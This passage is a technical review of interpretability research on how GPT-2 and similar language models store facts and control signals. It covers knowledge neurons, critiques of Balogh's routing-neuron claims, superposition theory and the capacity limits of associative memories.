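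Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Integrating a derivative gives the difference between the function's values at the endpoints, so the score equals P(w̄) − P(0). This is how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if someone set that neuron alone to zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

For each phrasing of a fact, they selected the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the maximum. They then kept only those that recurred across most phrasings, to filter out neurons that respond to grammar or particular words. This left about four neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared only 0.09. Doubling the activations of a fact's neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 31%. Zeroing them lowered it by an average of 29%, so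 most of the probability remained without them.

Balogh applied the method to layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, using 20 prompts and the 20 top-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of these were among his 27 named neurons, compared with the 0.18 expected by chance. As he acknowledges, this comparison exaggerates the significance of the overlap, because the method selects influential neurons and the named neurons are influential. More strikingly, eight of the named neurons were each in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, whether the answer was "Paris", "Jupiter" or "Au". He describes such neurons as routing information rather than storing it.

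Recurrence rules out one neuron per fact but not distributed storage, in which the same units help to store many facts, as in the scheme of Hinton and his co-authors. The stronger evidence comes from zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons. If they stored the answer, its probability should fall, but it rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, by as much as 24.3 points, and fell clearly for only one. Balogh concludes that these neurons push the prediction towards function words and partly mask a fact that attention has supplied. Only ablating attention heads lowered the answer's probability, by 1.4 points. Balogh also copied the top 20 activations from one country's prompt into another's, but this did not transfer the capital in any of five attempts.

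The rise of 8.0 points is hard to reconcile with the definition of the score. Removing a neuron with a high positive score lowers the probability of the answer, so removing 20 of them could raise it only if they interact strongly. Alternatively, Balogh may have ranked the neurons by the absolute value of their scores, which would include neurons that make the answer less likely. Dai and colleagues would not have called those knowledge neurons. Balogh does not say which ranking he used.

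Balogh also doesn't mention the comparison across phrasings. It might not have changed much, since a neuron that scores highly for every prompt would easily pass that filter. But in BERT almost no neurons recurred across relations, so the two models may differ. Balogh leaves open whether his conclusion applies to BERT. Zeroing only the roughly 13 neurons in each top 20 that are not on his list of 27 would show whether any of them support a particular fact.

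Evidence from a larger model suggests that function-word neurons can hide more specific ones. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, adapted the same scoring method to Meta's Llama-2-7B. They used multiple-choice questions so that the model could give even a long answer as a single letter. The neurons that scored highly across many questions tended to be in the top layer, and they promoted words like "in" and "and", punctuation marks, or the option letters themselves. These neurons closely resemble the ones Balogh found.

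Chen and colleagues then reduced the scores of neurons that recurred across questions and dropped the most common ones. On school subjects such as biology and physics, this left about 13 neurons per question. Suppressing them changed the probability of the correct answer 5.6 times as much for that question as for unrelated ones. The ratio was 1.8 when the common neurons were left in, and 1.0, meaning no selectivity, for the method of Dai and colleagues adapted to the same task. So more specific neurons may lie below the routing neurons that make up most of the top of the list. This is still far from one neuron per fact, since any two subjects shared 35% to 49% of their neurons, and suppression flipped the model's answer in only 18% of cases.

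Another objection is that the scores are not specific to knowledge. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies Dai and colleagues' search to grammar. In BERT, the search found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron also made "both" and "several" less likely before plural nouns, although neither word had been part of the search. It had the same effect on "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but is also grammatical with a singular one ("scattered rioting"). The neuron therefore seems to track which words appear together rather than the grammatical rule.

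Suppressing such neurons reversed the model's choice between singular and plural in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and others in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues also found that grammar and facts were localized to a similar degree, in the same upper layers. They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. Whether that is right depends partly on how strictly one defines knowledge. A pattern that makes "Paris" likely after "The capital of France is" fails their standard if it doesn't carry over to related statements, but training still stored it in the weights.

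Their result is a problem for a strict division between control and content, because the same method finds neurons for a grammatical rule and neurons for a fact, and we can't tell them apart by their scores. Balogh similarly says that the method conflates influence with storage. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that some facts have no fixed set of knowledge neurons, and proposes linking neurons to the query rather than the fact and taking attention into account. Each of Balogh's lists comes from a single prompt, so it may reflect the wording of the prompt as much as the fact.

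### Mismatched counts

Balogh's switch to absolute activations in April also affects these tests. A neuron whose input lies between roughly −1.5 and −0.25 has an activation below −0.1, so it counts as on under the April definition but not under the March one. This probably explains why full consensus covers 25.9% of tokens in March and 38% in April.

It may also explain why the MLP starts to lower the average probability of the correct token between three and four consensus neurons in March but between four and five in April, although Balogh describes the two as matching.

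Balogh's figures also disagree on how specific the exception handler is to exceptions. He gives a maximum enrichment of 2.0 in one place, meaning that some neuron fires twice as often on exceptions as it does overall, but the maximum in his detailed table is 1.41. That value belongs to N2123, which fires on every exception because exceptions are defined as the tokens where it fires. Most of the other exception neurons are about as active on ordinary text as on exceptions, so the 2.1% rise in perplexity measures the effect of removing 20 neurons rather than a path that only exceptions take.

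### Larger models and the capacity hypothesis

Balogh writes that the pattern does not replicate cleanly in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large, but his tables for those models use the same neuron numbers as in GPT-2 Small. The same number doesn't identify a corresponding neuron in another model, because the numbering is arbitrary: shuffling the neurons in an MLP, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Neuron 2123 of GPT-2 Medium is in effect a randomly chosen neuron, and it fires on about 2% of tokens however many of the other seven are active.

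The Medium table also describes layer 11 of 24, whereas the April paper predicts a routing program only in the last layer. Balogh did tabulate the last layer of GPT-2 Large, where the firing rate of neuron 2123 rises from 1.6% when none of the seven are active to 10.1% when three are. He describes this as a mild version of the gradient in GPT-2 Small, but it runs in the opposite direction. He acknowledges in an appendix that he reused the neuron numbers, and he leaves a proper search to future work. No independent replication of either paper seems to have appeared by October 2026.

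Balogh nevertheless tries to explain the apparent failure, and his explanation, if correct, would undercut his thesis. A layer with only 3,072 neurons may be too narrow for smooth computation and be forced into sharp switching. Wider layers, with 4,096 neurons in Medium and 5,120 in Large, would have less need of it. Routing would then be a way of compressing a computation into a small model, and we could infer little from it about larger ones. Balogh calls this the most important alternative explanation and says that it fits the data from the larger models. But those data cannot count for or against it, because nobody has yet looked for the larger models' own exception and consensus neurons. Testing the explanation would require searching for such neurons from scratch in Medium and Large, and also in versions of GPT-2 with narrower layers, where it predicts even sharper switching.

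## Why would some signals get their own neuron while others share?

The theory of superposition is another possible explanation for clean routing neurons, alongside Balogh's capacity hypothesis. A network with more features than dimensions can't give every feature its own dimension. Training tends to give separate dimensions to the features that matter most to the loss, while the rest share dimensions or aren't represented. If control signals are common and important and each fact is rare, this alone could make control signals readable and facts unreadable. Researchers have worked out the theory in detail for very small networks, but whether it explains particular neurons in GPT-2 is much less clear.

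### A network with too few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied the rationing in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature, such as whether a text is in French. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n numbers into a smaller number m of hidden values and then tries to restore them:

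h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU is a sharper relative of GELU that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. Training minimizes the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how heavily an error in feature i counts. Nobody sets such weights in a language model. There, a feature is important if representing it accurately improves the predictions a lot.

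In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five hidden dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the five most important features each got their own dimension and the network ignored the other 15. As sparsity rose, the network represented more features by placing them in opposite directions along the same line. The less important features shared a line first, and the most important ones did so last.

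Sparsity has this effect because of what happens when only one feature is active. If that feature has the value 1, the loss is

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first term penalizes misreading the active feature, and the sum penalizes its interference with absent features. When two directions point away from each other, Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative and ReLU removes the interference completely. This kind of sharing causes errors only when several features are active at once, which rarely happens if they are sparse.

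### A control signal and a fact

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of this theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores h = f₁ − f₂, then reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct unless both features are active, when they cancel and the network reads both as absent. The expected squared error is 2p². If the dimension stored only one feature and the network always read the other as absent, the error would be p, so sharing gives a lower error when p is below one half.

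The same calculation works for features with different frequencies. Suppose a control signal is active on 80% of tokens, each fact is used on 1 token in 100,000, and they all occur independently. When one fact is in use, a second fact sharing its dimension interferes 1 time in 100,000, while a control signal would interfere 80% of the time. If all errors count equally, the options for a single dimension compare as follows.

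| Use of the dimension | Expected squared error per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Two facts share it | 0.0002 |
| One fact has it, the other is dropped | 10 |
| The control signal and a fact share it | 16 |
| The control signal has it, the fact is dropped | 10 |
| The fact has it, the control signal always reads as active | 200,000 |

Two facts should therefore share a dimension, because this cuts the error 50,000-fold compared with dropping one of them. But the control signal should have the dimension to itself, since sharing it with a fact does more damage than forgetting the fact. This explains which features share, but not how many facts a given number of weights can hold.

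The figure of 80% overstates the contrast, however, because a neuron with a bias could just as well represent the absence of the control signal, which occurs on only 20% of tokens. Sharing would then produce an error of 4 per million tokens, and the fact would share the dimension after all. The relevant frequency is how often a signal departs from its default, which is at most half the time for a yes/no signal. So if the control signal and the fact are equally important, frequency alone can't guarantee the control signal its own dimension.

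A signal can get its own neuron if it is important enough. Let p₁ be how often the signal departs from its default, p₂ how often a fact that could share its dimension is in use, and r how much an error in the signal counts relative to an error in the fact. The expected loss is (1 + r)p₁p₂ if they share and p₂ if the fact is dropped, so the signal keeps the dimension to itself if p₁ > 1/(1 + r). If p₁ is 20%, the signal has to be more than four times as important as the fact. For Balogh's exception neuron N2123, which fires on 11.3% of tokens, r would have to be nearly 8.

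N2123 falls far short of this. Zeroing it changes the average log-probability by less than about 0.001, even on tokens where it is almost always active. A fact that raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 50% adds 3.9 to the log-probability whenever the model uses it. By this measure, r is far below 1, and N2123 should share its dimension with facts. If the effect is small only because other neurons compensate for its loss, the model is using several dimensions for one signal, which is odd if dimensions are scarce.

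### Dedicated, shared or missing

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to any number of dimensions by defining the capacity of a feature:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

This is the fraction of a dimension that feature i has to itself. The sum includes feature i, so Cᵢ is 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others, and smaller if any of them overlap with it. Two features in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each. Five features arranged as a regular pentagon in a plane have 2/5 each, which adds up to the plane's two dimensions. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so the features share a limited total.

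If training finds the best allocation, it adds capacity wherever this lowers the loss most, until the budget runs out. Let λ be the benefit of a little more capacity at that point. Each feature then has one of three outcomes:

- **A dedicated dimension (Cᵢ = 1).** More capacity would still be worth more than λ, but the feature already has a full dimension.
- **A shared dimension (0 < Cᵢ < 1).** The benefit of more capacity has fallen to exactly λ.
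- **No representation (Cᵢ = 0).** Even the first bit of capacity is worth less than λ.

Features share only if capacity has diminishing returns. If each addition is worth more than the last, the best allocation gives each feature either a full dimension or none. Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network whose neurons square their inputs and whose target is Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The result depends on the features' kurtosis k, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. If k is at most 3, no features share. If k is above 3, a feature gets its own dimension when vᵢ is above a threshold λ, shares when vᵢ is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, and is not represented when vᵢ is lower.

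If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and then takes one of two opposite values, k equals 1/p. At p = 20%, features share only within a twofold range of importance. At 1 in 100,000, the range is about 50,000-fold, wide enough to include many minor features that would otherwise not be represented. A sufficiently important feature still gets its own dimension, however sparse the features are. Suppose there are N features in D dimensions, and all but one are equally important. The remaining feature is certain to get its own dimension if it is (N − 1)/(D − 1) times as important as each of the others, or about 33 times for 100,000 features in 3,000 dimensions.

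All the features in this model follow the same distribution, so it doesn't cover the case of a common signal competing with rare facts. Elhage and colleagues tested a small version of that case. They trained networks with five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, and then changed the frequency of one feature. When that feature was more common, the other four features' directions moved away from it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution no longer represented it. This is the most direct support for the frequency argument, though it concerns only five artificial features.

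### From a dimension to a neuron

A feature can have its own dimension without having its own neuron. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45° to the neurons' axes. Both features have a capacity of 1 and don't interfere, but each neuron responds to both. Rotating all the directions together never changes capacity, so we can't tell from the budget argument alone whether a control signal will be visible in a single neuron.

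A nonlinearity in the hidden layer makes the neurons' axes special. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, each 20% less important than the one before. Without sharing, the layer could handle only 20 features, because each absolute value takes two neurons to compute: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

| How often each feature is active | How the neurons divide the work |
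|---|---|
| 30% to 100% | Each neuron serves one feature |
| 10% | A few neurons serve slightly more than one |
| 3% | A few neurons each serve many unimportant features |
| 1% | More neurons are shared, but those for the most important features mostly serve one |
| 0.1% | Every neuron serves many features |

As features became rarer, the important ones kept dedicated neurons longest, as the split between dedicated and shared neurons would require. Once every feature was rare enough, even the important ones shared neurons. All 100 features were equally frequent, so the experiment shows the effect of importance but doesn't test what happens when common and rare features compete.

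Control signals in particular may line up with neurons because they need thresholds, though this is an inference that nobody seems to have proved for language models. Suppose a network should respond only when some quantity z exceeds a limit t. A neuron that reads z alone can compute ReLU(z − t), which is zero for every z below the limit. Suppose instead that the network spreads z over two neurons that also carry an unrelated quantity u, so that one reads z + u and the other z − u. Whether each neuron is on then depends on u as well, so the pair no longer reliably indicates whether z exceeds t. Content that later layers only add up needs no such cutoff, so the network can spread it over many neurons more easily.

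However, a neuron that applies a threshold to one signal can also take part in other computations. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas. To decide whether two inputs a and b were both present, a neuron computed ReLU(a + b − t), as the threshold argument suggests. But the networks distributed each decision across a group of neurons that repeated this computation, and the groups for different pairs overlapped, so each neuron took part in several decisions.

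Shi and colleagues also describe a mathematical construction by Hänni and others in which one layer makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable without giving any pair its own neuron. It works if few inputs are active at once, but the proof applies only to extremely wide layers. For a million inputs, one factor in the required width is alone about 25 billion. So a network can in principle distribute yes/no decisions, but the construction doesn't show whether training leads it to do so.

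Whether a signal gets its own neuron can depend on the loss. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a layer of 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to 100 sparse features. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, the network spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Language models train on log-probability, so neither result applies to them directly.

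A readable neuron can also emerge from a shared code, without any control signal in the data. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress ten features into five neurons and then reconstruct them. In one solution, one neuron marked whether the active feature was important, while other neurons identified the feature. Someone inspecting that neuron might well call it a routing neuron, although the distinction arose because the network had to fit ten features into five neurons.

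Shi and colleagues report a finding by Lecomte and others that features can share neurons even when there are enough for all of them, so a shared neuron doesn't prove that dimensions were scarce. Random initial weights can start two features on the same neuron, and some kinds of noise or regularization keep them there. Rotation, random initialization and scarcity can all produce neurons with mixed responses, and nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained language model.

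### Resistance to noise

Balogh suggests another reason for on/off neurons, though he calls it speculative. Features overlap in the residual stream, so whatever a neuron reads from it contains interference. Digital communication copes with noise by using a few well-separated signal levels, so that a small disturbance doesn't change the message. Similarly, a neuron that is clearly on or clearly off would give a reliable signal from a noisy input. Balogh therefore expects trained neurons to avoid the transition zone of GELU, where a neuron is only partly on.

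His measurements of the consensus neurons fit this poorly. On average, these neurons' activations exceed 0.1 on 74.5% of tokens but exceed 1.0 on only 23.4%, so a typical consensus neuron is between the two on about half of all tokens. Those activations correspond to inputs of roughly 0.2 to 1.1, where GELU is still curved. N2123 is somewhat more like a switch, since it exceeds 1.0 on just over half of the tokens where it exceeds 0.1.

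If noise matters in GPT-2, it could explain why some signals are on/off, but not why a single neuron would carry one. Engineers usually make a message reliable by spreading it over many noisy symbols and combining them, which favours distributed codes. Hänni and others propose a design for deeper logical circuits that uses both on/off values and a distributed code, though they give only a proof sketch. Extra layers round the values back to clean levels so that errors don't accumulate, but the values stay in superposition throughout.

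### Are common patterns just easier to find?

All of these arguments assume that control signals really are more local than facts. Some of the difference may come from how researchers search, because frequent and simple patterns are the easiest to notice and name. A signal active on 80% of tokens occurs 400,000 times in Balogh's 500,000 tokens, while a fact used on 1 token in 100,000 occurs about five times. If GPT-2 had a neuron for that fact alone, comparing firing rates between large groups of tokens would almost certainly miss it and leave it among the unnamed 3,040.

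Labelling neurons from their top examples alone, which is the usual method and the one Balogh used, can also make a shared neuron appear to represent only one feature. In the absolute-value networks, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, and only the weaker ones were mixed. Even a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence, because a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and others, cited by Shi and colleagues, found coherent patterns for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

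This objection applies to the names of the routing neurons and to the claim that the remaining neurons are unreadable. It does not explain the consensus gradient, which Balogh measured without using the names. But it makes the frequency argument harder to test, because frequency affects both whether a signal should get its own neuron and whether anyone would notice that neuron. Reports of access neurons for rarely mentioned entities also count against the argument.

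### What would separate the explanations

The cleanest test would be to train small language models on artificial text, where researchers know every control signal and fact and can set how often each one matters. If frequency and importance decide which features get their own neurons, a fact as common and important as a control signal should get one too, and a rare, minor control signal should share. If thresholds are the reason, control signals should still be concentrated in fewer neurons than facts that are equally common and important. If the split is mostly a product of the search, it should shrink once researchers score every neuron against the complete list of signals. Researchers could test Balogh's suggestion by adding noise to the residual stream during training. If it is right, the division between on and off should become sharper.

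In existing models, researchers can at least balance the text they test on. They could collect a thousand sentences for each of many facts and a thousand for each of many grammatical patterns, then search both sets for selective neurons in the same way. The neurons' labels would have to predict weak activations as well as strong ones, on sentences the researchers hadn't used to write the labels.

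Widening the layers would test the superposition account against Balogh's capacity hypothesis. If the superposition account is right, important control signals should keep their neurons in a wider layer, and some rarer features should gain their own because more dimensions are available. The capacity hypothesis instead predicts that routing neurons should fade as layers widen. Balogh also proposes pruning larger models, or removing some of their weights or neurons, to see whether sharp routing returns with less capacity.

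Elhage and colleagues made a related prediction about mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks for each token. These models can add neurons with little extra computation, so they should rely less on superposition and have more neurons with a single job. Shi and colleagues looked for a direct test of this prediction but found none.

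## Why are facts spread across many weights?

A linear associative memory is a single matrix that turns each input vector into the output vector paired with it. The idea dates from the early 1970s and is the simplest model of how a layer could turn "capital of France" into "Paris". Theorists have worked out how many facts can share the matrix's weights and what those weights then look like.

### Ten thousand facts in one matrix

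Suppose each fact i has a key kᵢ, a vector that represents a question such as "capital of France", and a value vᵢ, a vector that represents the answer. These keys and values belong to facts, whereas the ones in the MLP equation belonged to neurons. Let them all be random vectors of length 1 with d coordinates. The simplest memory adds up one matrix for each of N facts:

W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

The entry of vᵢkᵢᵀ in row a and column b is coordinate a of the value times coordinate b of the key. Multiplying W by the key of fact j gives

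Wkⱼ = vⱼ(kⱼ·kⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ)

Because kⱼ has length 1, the first term equals vⱼ, the correct answer. The second term is interference from facts whose keys overlap with kⱼ. The memory gives each candidate answer u the score u·Wkⱼ and picks the candidate with the highest score, much as GPT-2's unembedding matrix scores tokens.

The dot product of two random unit vectors averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d. Each interfering fact adds the product of two such numbers, (vⱼ·vᵢ)(kᵢ·kⱼ), to the correct answer's score, and this product has a typical size of 1/d. N of these products with random signs add up to about √N/d. The scores of wrong answers contain roughly the same noise but no signal. The scores below are for GPT-2 Small's width of 768, with 10,000 facts and 50,000 candidate answers.

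| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 ± 0.13 |
| Typical wrong answer | 0 ± 0.13 |
| Highest-scoring wrong answer | About 0.6 |

The last row uses the standard estimate that the largest of M random draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln M) standard deviations above the mean. The correct answer scores highest unless noise pulls its score down towards 0.6, which happens for roughly one fact in a thousand.

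W has 589,824 entries, or 59 per fact. Each entry is a sum of 10,000 products, one from every fact, so no entry belongs to a particular fact. Zeroing a single entry typically changes a fact's score by about 0.0002, so ablating weights one at a time would never locate "Paris". Zeroing a random half of the entries halves the correct scores and reduces the noise by a factor of √2. This harms recall as much as doubling the number of facts would, but most facts would still be recalled.

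The interference grows with the number of facts. The highest wrong score reaches 1 when N is about d²/(2 ln M), or 27,000 facts in this example. Around that point, recall of a typical fact becomes unreliable, and storage takes about 22 weights per fact.

One step of gradient descent can produce this matrix if the objective is simply to raise the correct scores, as Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. The gradient of vⱼ·Wkⱼ with respect to W is vⱼkⱼᵀ, which has nonzero entries almost everywhere. So a fact spreads over the whole matrix even when there is plenty of room. With more than 768 keys, the keys cannot all be perpendicular, so the facts also become entangled.

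### How much better can a matrix do?

A matrix built by a better method than the plain sum might hold far more facts. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact limit for random keys and values, with as many candidate answers as facts. As the number of facts n and the width d grow, some matrix recalls all n facts if d² is above 2n ln n by a fixed proportion, and no matrix does if d² is below it by a fixed proportion. At a width of 768, the limit is about 28,700 facts.

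To prove that no matrix can do better, they wrote each requirement as an inequality. For a matrix W to score the answer to fact i above the answer to fact j when given kᵢ, (vᵢ − vⱼ)·Wkᵢ must be positive. Beyond the limit, they could find positive multipliers that make the weighted sum of the matrices (vᵢ − vⱼ)kᵢᵀ zero. If some W met every requirement, the sum of the values (vᵢ − vⱼ)·Wkᵢ with the same weights would have to be both zero and positive, so no such W exists.

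The plain sum falls short of this limit if it has to recall every fact. With n facts and width d, it needs d² to exceed 8n ln n, which allows about 8,200 facts at a width of 768. A typical fact can still be recalled when the sum stores many more than that, but among thousands of facts, a few will have enough noise to be recalled wrongly. To reach the limit, Barnfield and colleagues kept the sum for most facts and reserved a small share of the coordinates to correct the failures.

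Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, compared the best weights with the plain sum. In the sum, the correct scores vary as much as the wrong ones, so some facts have a large margin and others have none. The best weights lift each correct score just above the expected highest wrong score, which evens out the margins without making the storage any more local. They also calculated that if the matrix has to pass through a narrower layer, with half as many hidden units as dimensions, the limit falls by only about 8%.

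All these limits are approximate at realistic sizes. The networks that Giorlandino and colleagues trained held more facts than the formula predicts, because the true threshold approaches the predicted value very slowly as the number of facts grows.

An overfull memory loses its facts gradually. Barnfield and colleagues' formula for a looser kind of recall implies that a matrix of width 768 could store about 73,000 facts and still rank almost every correct answer in the top 1% of candidates. Such a ranking would be a poor final prediction, but it could be useful in the middle of a transformer, where later layers can refine it.

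### What would one fact per neuron cost?

Local storage can work perfectly. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) hand-built an MLP that has three dedicated neurons for each subject-answer pair. One neuron returns the answer from the subject and the relation, and the other two recover the relation or the subject from the rest of the fact.

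For the pair of France and Paris, the first neuron's key is the vector for "France" plus the vectors for all relations that link the two, such as "capital". Its value is the vector for "Paris". All the vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The query "France" plus "capital" matches both parts of the key, so the neuron's input is 2. The neurons square their inputs, so its activation is 4, which is the score for "Paris". Any other answer scores 2 in total, with 1 from a neuron that matches only the subject and 1 from a neuron that matches only the relation. The correct answer therefore always has the highest score, and the neuron is easy to label.

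This design needs three neurons for every combination of subject and answer, so GPT-2 Small's 3,072 neurons per layer would be just enough for 32 subjects and 32 answers. Leaving out the pairs that no fact links would reduce this to at most three neurons per fact. If each remaining pair had a single fact, the layer would hold 1,024 facts and use about 4,600 parameters for each, compared with about 22 weights per fact for the matrix at its limit.

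Huang and colleagues chose this design to simplify their analysis of fine-tuning, and they note that overlapping vectors would need far fewer parameters. Nichani and colleagues had proved this for MLPs. If the keys and answers are random vectors, the number of facts an MLP can store grows almost in proportion to its parameter count. In their experiments, the number of parameters needed to recall N facts was proportional to N log N for both linear memories and MLPs.

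The proof starts from an MLP whose neurons have random input weights. Each neuron's output vector is a weighted sum of the answers to all the facts. Together, the neurons approximate

MLP(kⱼ) ≈ Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ)ᵖ

where p is a power that can be higher in a wider layer. Raising the similarities to a power suppresses interference. The correct key's similarity to itself is 1 and stays 1, but a chance similarity of 0.036, which is typical at a width of 768, falls to 0.0013 when squared. That is how the nonlinearity lets the layer hold more facts than a single matrix of the same width. Each neuron responds to an arbitrary mixture of questions and adds an arbitrary mixture of answers, so it has no job that anyone could name, even though the layer as a whole recalls every fact.

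Nichani and colleagues also showed that in a one-layer transformer, either the attention weights or the MLP weights can store the facts, as long as there are enough of those weights. So if an answer reaches the last MLP through attention, as Balogh suggests, the attention weights themselves may have supplied it.

### Measured capacity

Experiments on trained transformers measure capacity in bits. Picking one of 50,000 equally likely answers takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. The best possible linear memory stores n facts of log₂ n bits each in 2n ln n weights, which is about 0.72 bits per weight.

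Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies with randomly chosen attributes, such as birth date and university. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random token sequences instead. They measured how much of a sequence a model had memorized by how many fewer bits were needed to encode the sequence using the model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar measurement for random labels in another family of transformers.

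| Source | What the model memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, with each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, with each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences, 16-bit training | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences, 32-bit training | 3.8 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78–0.83 |

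*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but the last row shows that this figure depends on the data and the model. The more consistent finding is that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as the theory predicts.

Architecture mattered less than one might expect. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the MLP layers entirely, the models still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, which agrees with the theoretical result that attention can store facts. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, so the facts took up about a quarter of the bits in the rounded weights. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

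At 2 bits per parameter, the 4.7 million parameters in one of GPT-2 Small's MLP layers could hold about 600,000 facts of 15.6 bits each, or nearly 200 per neuron. A model trained on ordinary text would store far fewer. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity for useful facts fell from 1 bit per parameter to about 0.05 when seven eighths of the training text was useless and each fact appeared 100 times. Even at that rate, the layer could hold about five facts per neuron. A model that gave each fact its own neuron would leave most of this capacity unused.

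### A list without a rule

A memory can be spread across many weights and still be fully explained. One formula and a list of keys and values completely explain the matrix W, and anyone who has the key for "capital of France" can read the answer by multiplying W by it. If the facts are random, though, the list can't be made much shorter.

If each of 10,000 facts can have any of 50,000 answers, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of facts, and telling them apart takes about 156,000 bits. Fewer than one set in a thousand can have a description more than 10 bits shorter than that, because there aren't enough short descriptions for the rest. A full account of what the memory holds would therefore be about as long as the list of facts, however well someone understood the mechanism.

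The same limit applies to local storage. The hand-built MLP with three neurons per pair contains an equally long list, but with every entry in a labelled place. So no rule summarizes the facts because they are random, whereas the entries overlap because storing them separately would take more neurons. A control signal such as "a paragraph has just ended" has a short description however often the model uses it, so it is at least possible to describe the corresponding unit briefly.

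Real facts are only partly random. Most people born in France speak French, for example, and a model can use such patterns to store less information. The argument applies to the information it still has to store.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to reverse-engineer a fairly pure case of fact recall. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, completes prompts like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They chose this task because an athlete's name gives almost no clue to the sport.

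The process has three stages. Attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the parts of the name at its last token. MLPs 2 to 6 then convert the name into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Finally, attention heads in later layers carry the sport to the end of the prompt. The look-up happens in the middle stage, and the team tested two explanations of how it works.

The first hypothesis was that certain neurons detect a whole name, such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan", and directly output all the facts the model has stored about that person. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. But when the researchers replaced neurons' activations one at a time, the effects on different facts about him were only weakly correlated. The MLPs also depended on one another's outputs, so the model could not be looking up the facts in a single step.

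The second explanation was that the early MLPs scramble each name into an almost unique code and the later ones look the code up. A pure code would carry no information about the sport, but the classifier became steadily better at reading the sport throughout the layers supposedly doing the scrambling. The team rejected the strict version but thought a looser one might be partly true. They also found a neuron in layer 5 that fired more for baseball players, but it also responded to other sports-related text.

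They concluded that these MLPs probably act as a look-up table with little internal structure, and recommended treating them as a black box that turns names into useful vectors. They also trained small networks to memorize random labels for pairs of integers. These networks were no easier to interpret, even though the team knew every item in the training data.

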